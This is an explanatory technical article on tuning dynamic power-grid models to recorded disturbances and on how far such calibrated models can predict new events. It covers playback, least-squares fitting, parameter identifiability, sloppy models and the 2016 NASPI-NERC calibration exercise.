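# Calibrating Grid Models to Past Disturbances and Predicting New Ones

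## How grid models are tuned and tested against recorded disturbances

Engineers use mathematical models to plan and run electricity grids. A model lets them compute what would happen if a line failed or a large power plant shut down, which they can rarely try on the grid itself. They use the results to decide how much power each part of the grid may carry and what equipment to build. To test a model, engineers use disturbances that their instruments have recorded. A disturbance is a sudden change on a running grid, such as a short circuit or the loss of a power plant. Engineers simulate the disturbance, compare the simulation with the recording, and adjust the model until the two agree. They then use the adjusted model to predict the effects of events that have not happened.

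On July 4, 2012, the grid of western North America lost 1,700 megawatts of generation in Arizona. *Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev and colleagues, 2014) reports that when engineers simulated the event, their model poorly matched the grid's frequency and the extra power that flowed along a major transmission path. After they corrected the data for the generators' governors, the controls that raise or lower a turbine's output as frequency changes, the simulation matched the recording more closely. Both comparisons used the same disturbance, which leaves open how well the corrected model would predict a different one, such as the loss of two plants on a windy night with few conventional generators running, which nobody has ever recorded.

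Grid operators have long asked whether a model tuned to past disturbances can predict new ones. More recently, the question has also come up in artificial intelligence, where one proposal is to deploy a controller only with a proof that it stays safe relative to a world model, a mathematical description of its surroundings. For a controller on the grid, the world model would be the kind of model engineers tune to past disturbances.

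### What a dynamic grid model contains

A grid model is a set of equations together with the numbers that go into them. Engineers write equations for each generator and each major piece of transmission equipment, then combine them into a model of the whole system. A static model gives voltages and power flows at one moment. A dynamic model follows them through time, and Silverstein, Andersen and colleagues (2015), in *Model Validation Using Phasor Measurement Unit Data*, put its usual time scale at milliseconds to seconds. That is the stretch in which a grid either settles after a fault or comes apart. In compact form a dynamic model looks like this:

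$$\frac{dx}{dt}=f(x,y,u,p),\qquad 0=g(x,y,u,p)$$

The vector $x$ holds quantities that take time to change, such as the speed of a generator's rotor and the magnetic flux in its windings. The vector $y$ holds quantities that adjust so fast that the model treats their changes as instantaneous, such as the voltages at the two ends of a line. External inputs go into $u$. The parameters, $p$, are numbers that stay fixed while the simulation runs, such as the inertia of a rotor, the gain of a voltage regulator, and the time a steam valve takes to open.

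A generator's controls determine much of what it does in the first seconds after a fault, and they have their own equations. The excitation system regulates voltage by changing the current in the rotor. The governor regulates speed, and a power system stabilizer damps the slow swings of power that can build up between distant groups of machines. Loads are the roughest part of the model because modellers can't write an equation for every refrigerator and air conditioner in a city, so they use a few aggregate equations instead.

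A standard generator model described in *Advanced Model Validation and Calibration using Synchrophasors* (Wang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) has eleven parameters to tune, including reactances, time constants and two values for magnetic saturation. Modeling the generator's controls adds more. The Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the transmission grid in the US Pacific Northwest, had recorders on 130 conventional generators by 2015.

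Planners use the finished model to decide what to build, and operators use it to set limits on how much power a transmission path may carry. Both use it to simulate lists of contingencies, which are possible failures or sets of failures. According to the *Summary of Proposed Reliability Standard* (2025) from IESO, Ontario's grid operator, models that are too optimistic risk under-investment and outages, while models that are too pessimistic lead to inefficient operation.

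The western blackout of August 1996 is the standard example of a planning model overstating a grid's stability. After a string of equipment failures, power on the lines between Oregon and California began to oscillate. The oscillation grew until the grid broke apart, and more than seven million people lost power. When engineers simulated the same conditions in their planning model, the oscillation died away. Western utilities responded with a programme of regular plant testing, which led to the use of recorded disturbances to check models.

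### Playback, step by step

The recordings come mostly from phasor measurement units (PMUs), which record voltage, current and frequency with synchronized time stamps, typically at least 30 times a second. Older control-room systems take a reading every two to four seconds, which is too slow to show a power swing that lasts a second or two.

With a PMU at the point where a plant joins the grid, an engineer can test the plant's model by itself, using a method called playback. The engineer feeds the recorded voltage and frequency into the model in place of the rest of the grid. The model then computes the plant's active power (the part that does useful work) and reactive power (the part that flows back and forth and supports voltage). The engineer compares the two computed curves with the measured ones.

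Playback is cheaper than the traditional staged test, which takes the generator out of normal service and costs $15,000 to $35,000 per generator, according to Wang and colleagues. It needs no model of the surrounding grid, works with a disturbance hundreds of miles away, and lets the plant keep running. However, playback cannot show how a plant model's errors would affect the rest of the grid, because the recording fixes the voltage. In a simulation of the whole grid, an error in the computed power would shift the voltage, other plants would respond, and the error could grow. A plant model that does well in playback can therefore still cause errors in the system model, so engineers have to test the system model separately, as they did for the Arizona event.

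The PMU's location also matters. Many PMUs are at the nearest substation, where the recording mixes the output of several generating units and a transformer. The analyst then has to model everything between the PMU and the generator, and any mistake in those extra models affects the comparison.

If the curves differ, tuning begins. *Roles of Dynamic State Estimation in Power System Modeling, Monitoring and Operation*, by an IEEE task force (Zhao, Netto and colleagues, 2020), divides the work into four steps. The engineer first checks for blunders, such as a fractional value for a switch that can only be a whole number, swapped upper and lower limits, or the wrong on/off status for a controller. Sometimes a stabilizer is on in the model but the plant's operators have turned it off, and tuning is then the wrong remedy.

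The next step is a sensitivity analysis, in which the engineer changes one parameter slightly, runs playback again and sees how far the computed curves move. Parameters that move the curves a lot are candidates for adjustment. The rest keep their old values, because the recording has no information about them. The candidates vary with the event, since a drop in frequency makes the governor respond and a dip in voltage makes the excitation system respond. A calibrated model can still have half its parameters at the values the manufacturer supplied years ago.

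The third step is the adjustment itself. A common way to do it is to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$J(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{N}\bigl(z_k-\hat z_k(p)\bigr)^{\top}R^{-1}\bigl(z_k-\hat z_k(p)\bigr),\qquad p_{\min}\le p\le p_{\max}$$

- $p$ is the list of parameters chosen for adjustment, and $p_{\min}$ and $p_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values the engineer will accept for them.
- $k$ counts the samples in the recording, from 1 to $N$. Twenty seconds at 30 samples a second gives $N=600$.
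- $z_k$ is the pair of measured values, active and reactive power, at sample $k$.
- $\hat z_k(p)$ is the pair that the model computes at the same instant with parameters $p$.
- $R$ is the covariance matrix of the measurement errors, a table of how noisy each measurement is and how far the errors move together. Its inverse, $R^{-1}$, supplies the weights, and $\top$ marks the transpose that turns the expression into a single number.

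When the errors in the two measurements are independent, each sample contributes $(\Delta P/\sigma_P)^2+(\Delta Q/\sigma_Q)^2$, where $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$ are the misses in active and reactive power and $\sigma_P$ and $\sigma_Q$ are the typical sizes of the measurement errors. If $\sigma_P$ is 2 megawatts and $\sigma_Q$ is 4 megavars, a miss of 4 megawatts counts four times as much as a miss of 4 megavars. The weights are partly a matter of judgement, so the "best" fit also depends partly on judgement.

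Tuning tools differ in their methods. The one that Wang and colleagues describe in most detail, from the Electric Power Research Institute, can fit a generator's stator voltage and field current instead of its power output, and it gives every error the same weight. Its users set the bounds by engineering judgement. The institute also advises them to have good starting values before they tune to a recorded disturbance, which suggests that engineers can do little with one recording alone. Other tools use a Kalman filter, which goes through the recording sample by sample, correcting its estimates of the plant's condition and the parameters together. The filter attributes any mismatch partly to the equations and partly to the instruments, according to how large an error the engineer expects from each.

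A small $J$ means that the model with these parameters reproduces this recording. Other parameters may reproduce it equally well.

### Calibration, validation and prediction

The fourth step in the task force's list is to try the tuned model on other disturbances. Three activities need to be distinguished here. Calibration is adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches recorded data. Validation is comparing the output with measurements to judge whether the model is good enough for a stated use. Prediction is computing an event's outcome without having used that outcome to build the model.

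Usage in the industry is looser. In the 2015 report, Silverstein and colleagues describe calibration as fine-tuning a model that has already passed validation. The official American definition of validation, in the *Order Approving Inverter-Based Resources and Generators Modeling Reliability Standards* (2026) from FERC, the federal energy regulator, covers only comparing simulation with measurement to assess how closely they match. It does not set a passing threshold or mention the model's purpose.

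The distinction matters in practice because a recording can lose its value as a test. Zhao and colleagues recommend that an engineer who finds a mismatch on another event recalibrate the model and repeat the process until no inconsistency remains. This is sensible advice for getting a good model, but once the engineer has retuned the model to fit the second event, that event has become calibration data too, and a match with it no longer tests the model. A proper test needs a held-out event, a recorded disturbance that nobody used in the tuning, and after enough rounds of recalibration there may be none left.

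Bonneville's engineers compared PMU recordings with models developed by the plants' owners and found that 60 to 70 percent of the models did not accurately predict how the plants behaved. But Silverstein and colleagues report in the 2014 paper that models tuned with the Electric Power Research Institute's tool have predicted plants' responses to later disturbances well.

North American rules set a minimum frequency for checking grid models. Standard MOD-033-3 requires planners to compare their dynamic system model with a real local event at least once every 24 calendar months. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) lists the standard as effective from April 1, 2026. For models of single plants, NERC's *Verification and Validation of Dynamic Models and Data* (2025), a late draft of the companion standard MOD-026-2, sets the interval at ten years and allows a staged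 test in place of a recorded disturbance. Rohret's *MOD-026-1 vs. MOD-026-2* gives April 2029 as the date when owners' duties under the approved standard begin.

The choice of event is largely up to the planner. In comments NERC (2025) collected on the draft of MOD-033-3, one respondent objected that the wording gives planners a reason to pick an event late in the two-year window but none to pick the most relevant one.

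### What a match can and cannot establish

If the model, its inputs and the measurements are all correct, the simulation will match the recording. So if the simulation does not match, at least one of them is wrong. But a match does not prove that they are all correct, because a wrong model can also produce the right curve, for instance when two errors cancel.

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz made this argument about computer models of groundwater, climate and other natural systems in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994). They argued that a model can be proved true only if it describes a closed system, in which every relevant influence is known, and that natural systems are open. Modellers have to estimate inputs they cannot measure everywhere and make assumptions they cannot check, and more than one model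 can fit the same observations. The three authors were particularly doubtful about calibrated models, because the modeller has forced the fit, and they warned that a good match with past and present data does not guarantee equally good performance in the future. They thought observations could still confirm a model by degrees, with more numerous and varied matches giving more reason to think that the ideas behind it are sound.

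This argument applies less strongly to a power grid than to groundwater, because people built the grid and have the drawings. The laws that govern current in a line are not in doubt, and a plant's owner can read a voltage regulator's settings off the device. FERC's order uses "model verification" to mean confirming a model's structure and parameters against the equipment's documentation. (Oreskes and her co-authors use "verification" to mean proof of truth, a much stronger claim.) A grid model therefore has support that a groundwater model mostly lacks, and does not depend on matching disturbances alone. The argument applies more strongly to the parts of the grid without drawings, because customers choose what they plug in and plant staff change settings without telling the modellers.

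A mismatch between a model and a recording can come from a fault in the plant rather than an error in the model. In 2009 Bonneville's engineers noticed that a generator at the Grand Coulee dam had responded to an oscillation differently from its model. They suspected that the plant's stabilizer was not working, and the plant's operator confirmed it. The model was correct for a plant with a working stabilizer. If the engineers had retuned it to match the recording, they would have hidden the broken stabilizer behind plausible-looking parameters.

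Control theorists turned the same logic into a calculation. Roy Smith and John Doyle, in *Model Validation: A Connection Between Robust Control and Identification* (1992), started from the kind of model that designers of robust controllers use, which comes with an explicit allowance for its own errors. In a simple version,

$$z = Gu + \Delta(Wu) + v$$

where $u$ is the recorded input, $z$ the recorded output and $G$ the engineer's best model. The term $v$ is measurement noise up to some limit. The operator $\Delta$ stands for everything the model leaves out. Nobody knows what $\Delta$ is, but the engineer assumes that it cannot amplify a signal, and $W$ sets how large the omitted part may be. The test is whether any $\Delta$ and any $v$ within their limits could have produced the recording. If none could, the data invalidate the model together with its allowance for error. If some could,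 the model has survived, and that is all. The literature accordingly often calls the exercise model invalidation.

Kameshwar Poolla and colleagues, in *A Time-Domain Approach to Model Validation* (1994), showed how to run such tests directly on recorded time series, as convex optimisation problems that a computer can solve. One special case needs hardly any computing. Leave out the noise, and let $\Delta$ be any linear operator that may change over time but cannot react to the future. Write $r=z-Gu$ for the mismatch and $w=Wu$ for the allowance. A suitable $\Delta$ exists exactly when

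$$\sum_{k=1}^{t} r_k^2 \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{t} w_k^2 \qquad\text{for every } t \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } N$$

At every moment in the recording, the squared mismatch accumulated so far must be no larger than the squared allowance accumulated so far. A single violation rules out the model. If there is none, some permissible $\Delta$ turns this input into this output. The engineer must still assume that the real omitted part stays within its limit for unrecorded inputs. An engineer can always make a failing model pass by enlarging $W$, but a controller that has to be safe for everything in the larger set must then act more cautiously.

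Utilities do not run the test in this form because these methods deal mainly with linear models, and grid models are nonlinear and very large. The asymmetry that the test makes explicit still applies to grid models.

### Good enough for what?

Most engineers would accept all of this and keep using their models, with some justification. A utility doesn't need an exact model of a hydroelectric dam. In the 2015 report, Silverstein and colleagues count a model as accurate if it reflects reality well enough for its intended use. A planner who wants to know how far frequency will fall after a plant trips needs that number to within a few hundredths of a hertz, but can use a model that gets the flux in the windings slightly wrong.

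The western grid has 10 to 15 disturbances a year that engineers can use to validate models. If a plant's model has matched dozens of them with one set of parameters, including some that weren't used for tuning, engineers have strong reason to trust it for the next ordinary plant trip.

A grid model that matches ordinary trips may still be inadequate for other purposes, because the match is evidence only about ordinary trips. To predict something outside the recorded range, the engineer has to say which quantity must be right and how accurate it must be. The engineer also has to give some reason to believe that the model includes whatever will decide the outcome of the new event, with roughly the right parameter values, which is harder. Past matches provide that reason only for the parts of the model that the past events exercised.

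The thresholds in NERC's draft show how much smaller a recorded disturbance can be than the one a model is later used to study. To validate a plant's frequency response in Texas or the West, the owner needs a disturbance in which frequency fell or rose by at least 0.08 hertz; in the eastern grid, 0.04 is enough. A dip from 60 to 59.92 hertz would qualify in any of these grids. A planner might then use the same model to study a disaster in which frequency falls to 59.4 hertz, a dip more than seven times as deep. During that fall, the turbine's valves may open as far as they can go, or a protective relay may disconnect the plant. The recording of the small dip would show neither, so a model that left out both could still match it perfectly. To justify using the model at 59.4 hertz, the planner would have to show the relay settings, the valve limits and preferably a test that reached them.

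## Why different parameter values can reproduce the same disturbance

A valve limit cannot be estimated from a small dip in frequency if the turbine never reaches that limit. Even a parameter that does affect a recording can be impossible to estimate from it, because a change in another parameter can offset its effect. Engineers call this the problem of identifiability, which is whether the available data can determine a parameter's value.

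*Model Re-Validation/Invalidation and Calibration using PMU Disturbance Data* (Lesieutre, 2013) describes a test case with simulated disturbances in which a power plant model fitted the data with one of its gains set to 443, 400 or 250. Under the heading "Too Many Knobs to Turn", the slides also list alternative parameter sets, one of which puts the generator's inertia constant at 3.62 instead of 4.42. *Generator Parameter Validation & Calibration Tool* (Nayak and Chen, 2016) describes the same problem with a tool that tunes the 15 most sensitive of a generator's 60 to 70 parameters, and lists among its main lessons that the tool's results are not unique.

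The differences between parameter sets that fit past disturbances don't matter much if the sets all give the same predictions for new ones. Sometimes the predictions differ, and a model with two parameters is enough to show both cases.

### Two models, one recording

When a grid suddenly loses a power plant, frequency falls until two effects stop it. Governors open the valves of the remaining turbines, and customers' equipment draws less power, since many motors slow down with the frequency. Once both effects have run their course, frequency settles below its old value by

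$$\Delta f=\frac{\Delta P}{1/R+D}$$

Here $\Delta P$ is the lost generation. The governor response, $1/R$, is the extra power that governors supply for a given drop in frequency, and the load damping, $D$, is the fall in demand for the same drop. All quantities are in per unit, meaning they are fractions of the grid's rated power or normal frequency.

Suppose model A has a governor response of 19 and a load damping of 1, while model B has 17 and 3. A 60 Hz grid then loses 0.09 per unit of generation. The two parameters add up to 20 in each model, so both models predict that frequency will fall by $0.09/20=0.0045$ per unit, or 0.27 Hz, and settle at 59.73 Hz. If the instruments recorded 59.73 Hz, both models match that measurement.

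If the same loss happens on a night when operators have shut down half the plants that provide governor response, that response is halved. Model A then gives $0.09/(9.5+1)$, a drop of 0.514 Hz, so frequency settles at 59.486 Hz. Model B gives $0.09/(8.5+3)$, a drop of 0.470 Hz, so frequency settles at 59.530 Hz. If relays on this grid disconnect customers at 59.5 Hz, only model A predicts that some customers lose power.

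The example uses only the settled frequency. On a real grid, frequency usually dips below its settled value before the governors fully respond, and the relays would react to that dip. The shape of the dip could also help tell the two models apart.

### The sensitivity matrix

Engineers can look for this kind of trouble before they tune anything. They put the results of their sensitivity analysis into a table called the sensitivity matrix, or Jacobian, with a row for each measurement and a column for each parameter:

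$$J_{kj}=\frac{\partial \hat z_k}{\partial p_j}$$

($J$ stood for the sum of squared errors above, but from here on it means this matrix.) In *A Generic and Robust Model Validation & Calibration Software*, Wang, Menon and colleagues set out the matrix for a tool developed at General Electric. The upper rows hold the sensitivity of the plant's active power at each instant, and the lower rows hold that of its reactive power.

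If no column of the matrix is a combination of the others, changing any one parameter affects the recording in a way that changing the others cannot reproduce. The matrix then has full rank, and near the fitted values only one set of parameters gives the best fit. Wang, Menon and colleagues list two ways the matrix can fall short of full rank.

If a column is almost all zeros, its parameter barely affects this event, as with a valve limit that the turbines never reach.

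Or two columns can be nearly proportional to each other, so that the effects of the two parameters offset. For the settled frequency in the example, with sensitivities in hertz, the matrix has a single row:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-0.0135 & -0.0135\end{pmatrix}$$

Raising the governor response by 1 makes the frequency drop 0.0135 Hz smaller, and so does raising the load damping by 1. Raising one and lowering the other by the same amount therefore leaves the drop unchanged. Changes to three or more parameters can also cancel, in combinations that are much harder to spot.

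Offsetting effects are easier to miss than a column of zeros. A sensitivity analysis that varies one parameter at a time would correctly identify both the governor response and the load damping as influential, and therefore as candidates for tuning. The engineer has to compare the columns with each other to see that the two effects offset.

More recordings don't necessarily help the engineer tell the two parameters apart. Suppose the engineer collects ten plant trips of different sizes, all with the full set of governors in service. Each adds a row to the matrix, but the two entries in every row are equal because the settled frequency depends only on the sum of the two parameters. After ten events, the engineer knows accurately that the sum is 20 but still can't tell whether it is 19 plus 1 or 17 plus 3.

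### How uncertain is a new prediction?

The same matrix gives an estimate of how far to trust a prediction. Suppose that the measurement errors are independent of each other and all have the same typical size $\sigma$. By a standard result of least-squares fitting, the errors in the tuned parameters then have the covariance matrix $\sigma^2(J^{\top}J)^{-1}$. Let $J_{\text{new}}$ be the row of sensitivities for the quantity that the engineer wants to predict, worked out under the conditions of the new event. The variance of the prediction is approximately

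$$\sigma^2\,J_{\text{new}}\,(J^{\top}J)^{-1}J_{\text{new}}^{\top}$$

The formula approximates the model as linear near the fitted parameter values. It also assumes the model's equations are correct, so it covers only parameter uncertainty.

It is easier to read after splitting $J^{\top}J$ into its eigenvectors $v_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\sigma^2\sum_i \frac{(J_{\text{new}}v_i)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

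Each $v_i$ is a combination of parameter changes, such as "raise both equally" or "raise one and lower the other". The eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the recorded events responded to that combination, and $(J_{\text{new}}v_i)^2$ measures how strongly the new event responds to it. The variance is small when the new event depends only on combinations that strongly affected the recorded events. If the new event depends on a combination that barely affected them, the variance grows without bound as $\lambda_i$ approaches zero, because the recordings barely constrain that combination. If the new event doesn't depend on that combination either, its term in the sum is zero, and the prediction can be accurate even though the engineer can't determine the individual parameters from the recordings.

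Models A and B show both outcomes. If the grid loses 0.12 per unit with all its governors working, the frequency drop depends on the sum of the two parameters, as it did in the recorded events. Both models predict a drop of 0.36 Hz, and the engineer can rely on that prediction as long as the equation still holds, even though nobody has recorded a loss that large. If half the governor response is missing, each unit of governor response counts half as much as a unit of load damping, and $J_{\text{new}}$, calculated at model A's values, is roughly $(-0.024,\,-0.049)$. The prediction now depends on how the total of 20 is split between the two parameters. That split didn't affect any recorded event, so the formula gives no bound.

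In practice an engineer would limit $D$, since nobody believes that load damping is 500 or negative. If the engineer allows values of $D$ from 0 to 4 and keeps the sum at 20, the predicted drop lies between 0.45 and 0.54 Hz. The width of that range comes entirely from the engineer's opinion about $D$, not from the ten recordings.

Calibration tools depend on engineers' judgment more than their output suggests. When more than one set of values fits, Nayak and Chen advise running the optimisation several times and tightening each parameter's allowed range until the answer settles, with tight ranges for inertia and time constants and loose ones for gains. In one case the gain of a stabilizer went from 10 to 50. Setting ranges this way is a reasonable use of what engineers know about the equipment, but the calibrated values may then reflect the ranges as much as the disturbance.

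A better remedy is to use a recording that is sensitive to the parameter combination the existing data leave undetermined. In the example, this would be a recording of a plant trip that happened while some governors were out of service. The table gives the settled frequency drop after the same loss of 0.09 per unit, with different shares of the governor response available.

| Governor response available | Drop in model A (Hz) | Drop in model B (Hz) |
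|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.270 | 0.270 |
| 90% | 0.298 | 0.295 |
| 60% | 0.435 | 0.409 |
| 50% | 0.514 | 0.470 |

In this example, each reading of the settled frequency has a typical error of 0.005 Hz, and the engineer already has the recording with all governors in service. Adding an event at 90 percent makes the matrix full rank, so the parameters are strictly identifiable, but this helps little because the two models differ by only 0.003 Hz in that event. With these two recordings, the variance formula gives a typical error of about 0.10 Hz in the prediction for the half-strength grid, more than twice the gap between the models. With an event at 60 percent instead, the typical error falls to about 0.01 Hz, which is usually small enough to tell on which side of 59.5 Hz the frequency will settle. Here, one recording from near the conditions of interest improves the prediction more than any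 number of recordings from ordinary conditions, provided that the engineer knows how much governor response was in service at the time.

The 90 percent case illustrates a distinction that Evangelou, Stankovic and colleagues (2024) make in *Comparing analytic and data-driven approaches to parameter identifiability*. A model is structurally unidentifiable if different parameter values give exactly the same output, so that even perfect measurements could not separate them. It is practically unidentifiable if the outputs differ but noise hides the difference. The rank of the matrix gives a clear local test of structural identifiability, but practical identifiability has no agreed definition, and how much uncertainty is acceptable depends on what the engineer wants to predict.

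### What the first seconds add

The settled frequency is only one of hundreds of values in a recording. Load damping acts as soon as frequency changes, whereas governors need time to move their valves, so the two parameters should affect the initial fall in frequency differently. Suppose frequency has fallen by 0.2 Hz and the governors have barely moved. Demand has dropped by 0.003 per unit in model A and by 0.010 in model B, against a loss of 0.09, so frequency is falling about 8 percent more slowly in model B. A good recording might show that difference, but the engineer would also have to know the grid's inertia and the speed of its governors, which are further parameters to fit.

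The timing of a recording can strongly affect which parameters it determines. Evangelou and colleagues studied an eleven-parameter model of a single generator connected to a grid so large that the generator cannot disturb it. They used a record from 3 to 5 seconds after a disturbance, with every internal quantity of the generator visible. The eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$ spanned about eleven orders of magnitude, and by the team's chosen cutoff, the record could determine about six parameters. Inertia and damping were the hardest to identify. This surprised the team, because engineers traditionally link these two parameters to the slow final approach to a steady state and consider them the easiest to identify. The team attributed the result to a rotor speed that started close to its steady-state value, and suggested that a larger initial deviation or a change in load would make both parameters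 identifiable.

*Why the Swing Parameters Are Sloppy* (Kumar, Parimi, Stanković and colleagues, 2026) reports a different cause. Inertia and damping govern the rotor's swing, which dies out within roughly a second, so a record that starts at 3 seconds misses it. They have only faint effects on the rest of the response, and those effects look almost exactly like the effects of other parameters. Accounting for this similarity cut the information about inertia by a factor of more than 200. Both kinds of rank loss therefore occur here, one because the effects are weak and the other because changes in other parameters can offset them.

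Neither of the suggested remedies worked on the late record, but starting the record earlier did. With measurement errors typical of a PMU, a record from 0 to 2 seconds was enough to determine nine of the eleven parameters. Inertia was the most precisely determined, to about 0.1 percent. Damping could not quite be determined unless the initial disturbance was larger. Damping in this model is friction on the generator's rotor, not the load damping in models A and B, so the numbers don't apply to those models. They are also optimistic, as Kumar and colleagues point out, because a real PMU measures only at the generator's terminals.

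### The reply from "sloppy" models

One could argue that engineers worry too much about parameters. If every plausible set of parameters gives the same answer about whether the power will stay on, a planner doesn't need to know which set is right.

The best evidence for this view comes from biology. *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues, 2007) examined 17 published models of processes such as cell division and daily rhythms. In all of them, the eigenvalues were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale over many orders of magnitude, with no gap separating the important combinations from the rest. The paper calls such models sloppy. A few stiff combinations of parameters control nearly all of a sloppy model's behavior, and the other combinations can vary enormously with little effect.

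One of the 17 was a model of how rat cells respond to growth factors. Its 48 parameters had been fitted to 68 data points from 14 experiments, and every parameter was still uncertain by at least a factor of 50. Yet the fitted model made precise predictions of how the cells would behave under new interventions, and experiments confirmed some of them.

Gutenkunst and colleagues then used the same model to work out what would happen if biologists instead measured the parameters one by one. For one prediction, which involved 24 of the parameters, they would have to measure all 24 to within about 25 percent to do as well as the fit had. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a factor of 1,000 would probably make the prediction useless, even if biologists measured the other 23 precisely. A fit to the behaviour of the whole system constrains the stiff combinations directly,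 whereas the errors in separate measurements add up along those combinations, so the measurements have to be very precise. Grid engineers have an advantage over biologists because they can often read a setting off the device, but one poorly known value can make their predictions useless too.

The same paper calls a prediction from a single best-fit parameter set "of little value". Its alternative is to collect many parameter sets that all fit the data, compute the prediction with each, and see how far the predictions spread. In *Extracting falsifiable predictions from sloppy models*, Gutenkunst, Casey and colleagues (2007) wanted methods for building models from data to be judged partly on how they assess this uncertainty. For the grid in the example, the engineer would run model A, model B and everything between them. The predictions would agree for the larger plant trip but differ for the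 night with half the governors, so the engineer would know to find out more about load damping.

Some power system models are sloppy. Transtrum, Sarić and Stanković introduced the idea to the field in 2017 and 2018, and the generator studied by Evangelou and colleagues comes from that line of work. When that team removed the five least identifiable parameters, the remaining six-parameter model reproduced the generator's main variables to within a few percent on average, though its errors reached about 10 percent for two faster ones. The five missing parameters matter little to someone who only needs the slow recovery after this kind of disturbance, but someone studying the first second of the swing needs inertia, which was one of the five.

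Because a parameter's importance depends on the event, an engineer might try to choose events that together reveal every parameter. In *The limitations of model-based experimental design and parameter estimation in sloppy systems* (2016), White, Tolman, Transtrum and colleagues tested this approach on the same growth-factor model. Other researchers had searched more than 160,000 possible experiments and picked five that together should determine all 48 parameters to within 10 percent. White and colleagues simulated those five experiments with a more detailed 70-parameter model, which stood in for reality, and tried to fit the simpler model to the results.

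The simpler model did not fit the data. With about 7,000 data points, a good model should have had a sum of squared errors of around 7,000, in units of the measurement noise, but the sum was never below 96,000. The parameters were still fairly well constrained, to perhaps 40 percent, whereas some had previously been uncertain by a factor of a million. But the mismatch was so large that the error bars on the predictions now covered almost the whole range of possible outcomes. The simpler model had left out details of the chemistry that affected the new experiments but not the original ones.

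The second test used real data on how mouse intestinal cells survive radiation. A six-parameter model fitted the original 19 experiments reasonably well and explained why a large dose followed by a small one had a different effect from the reverse order. The team then added experiments chosen to estimate the parameters more precisely, bringing the total to 35. The model fitted this larger set badly and no longer predicted the difference between the two orders.

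White and colleagues conclude that some sloppiness may be what allows an incomplete model to make predictions. This holds as long as the new event depends on the same few parameter combinations as the old ones. They suggest choosing experiments that are controlled by the same combinations as a particular prediction, and leaving the other parameters loosely constrained. On a grid, that would favour recordings from conditions close to the contingency the planner is concerned about. However, we can't tell from two biological models how often a grid model would fail in this way. A poor fit to well-chosen experiments is also useful, because it reveals missing details that couldn't be detected from the original data.

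### Diagnostics for a whole network

Most of this research concerns one machine or one cell. On a grid, the parameters of the generators and the lines between them affect the same recordings. Albustami, Taha and Mahadevan (2026) developed a way to estimate them together in *DAE-Aware Bayesian Inference for Joint Generator-Network Parameter Estimation*. They tested it mainly on a standard miniature grid with three generators and nine buses (the nodes where lines, plants and loads connect). This grid has 21 unknowns: an inertia and a damping value for each generator, plus six resistances and nine reactances for the lines and transformers.

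Before estimating anything, they compute the curvature matrix $H=J^{\top}WJ$, where $W$ gives more weight to the more reliable and informative measurements. They then divide $H$ into blocks, one for each pair of parameter groups, and calculate an index of how much two groups $X$ and $Y$ overlap:

$$I_{XY}=\frac{\lVert H_{XY}\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert H_{XX}\rVert\,\lVert H_{YY}\rVert}}$$

The double bars denote the overall size of a block, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value near 0 means that the two groups have distinct effects on the measurements, and a value near 1 means that their effects overlap strongly. The value would be exactly 1 for governor response and load damping in the earlier example.

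On the nine-bus grid, resistances and reactances scored 0.46 against each other, which makes sense because together they determine how easily current flows through a line. Inertia and damping scored 0.05, and generator parameters scored only 0.01 to 0.04 against network parameters. The three authors present the index as a local diagnostic, which describes only parameter values near the chosen set and doesn't rule out an equally good fit from distant ones.

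Generator estimates can also be biased when the score is low. Suppose there is one generator parameter, $X$, and one network parameter, $Y$. If an engineer fixes $Y$ at a value that is wrong by $\delta$, the resulting error in the estimate of $X$ has a size of roughly $I_{XY}\sqrt{H_{YY}/H_{XX}}\;\delta$. When the data respond far more strongly to $Y$ than to $X$, the square root is large, so the error can be large even if the score $I_{XY}$ is small. Albustami, Taha and Mahadevan found biased generator estimates when they fixed the network at slightly wrong values, despite the low scores.

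Estimating all 21 parameters together worked well. The average error was 0.7 percent for inertia and 1.7 percent for damping, and all 21 true values fell inside the method's 95 percent intervals. But the conditions were favourable, since the experimenters used the same kind of model to generate the data and to fit it, and could apply pulses of load wherever they wanted. An operator who has to wait for disturbances can't choose which combinations occur.

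They also made a short run on a grid with 39 buses and 108 unknown parameters. The estimates were still within 5 percent on average for every group, and the simulated curves matched the true ones almost perfectly. But if the 95 percent intervals had been accurate, about 103 of them would have contained the true value, and only 14 did. Albustami and colleagues expect careful tuning to fix this. Until it does, an engineer who used those intervals in a prediction would get a range that is much too narrow, and could not detect the problem by checking how well the model matches the recording.

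## How models tuned on some disturbances perform on others

Few tests of tuned models on held-out events are public. In 2024, Wang, Agrawal and colleagues knew of only one benchmark dataset for comparing calibration tools, which came from an October 2016 workshop in Seattle.

### The Seattle exercise

NERC, which writes North America's grid reliability standards, held the workshop with the North American Synchrophasor Initiative (NASPI), a forum for people who work with PMUs. NASPI's *Model Verification Tools Technical Workshop* (2016) lists four teams in the calibration test: Electric Power Group, Georgia Tech, MathWorks and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory.

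*NASPI-NERC Workshop PPMV Tools Calibration Session Overview* (Quint and Ramasubramanian, 2016) describes an exercise in which the organizers gave teams models of a steam unit, a gas unit and a hydroelectric unit, all with known faults. For each unit, the teams also received recordings of voltage, frequency and power on the grid side of the plant's transformer during 12 disturbances. The teams tuned the models, and the organizers ran the tuned models on an additional dataset. According to Dudgeon, in *Power Plant Model Validation (PPMV)*, the data are stylized and do not represent actual equipment. This makes the exercise less realistic, but it also means the tuned parameters can be compared with true values, which engineers rarely have at a working plant.

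In Quint and Ramasubramanian (2016), *NASPI-NERC Workshop PPMV Tools Calibration Session Simulations*, the organizers concluded mainly that a team could get a good match without finding the actual parameters. They also thought that changing a few sensitive parameters could produce most of the improvement, and that calibration needs engineering judgement as well as curve fitting. Quint (2016) had stated NERC's position more bluntly that March, advising engineers to avoid numerical curve fitting altogether and to suspect a failed controller when the match is very poor.

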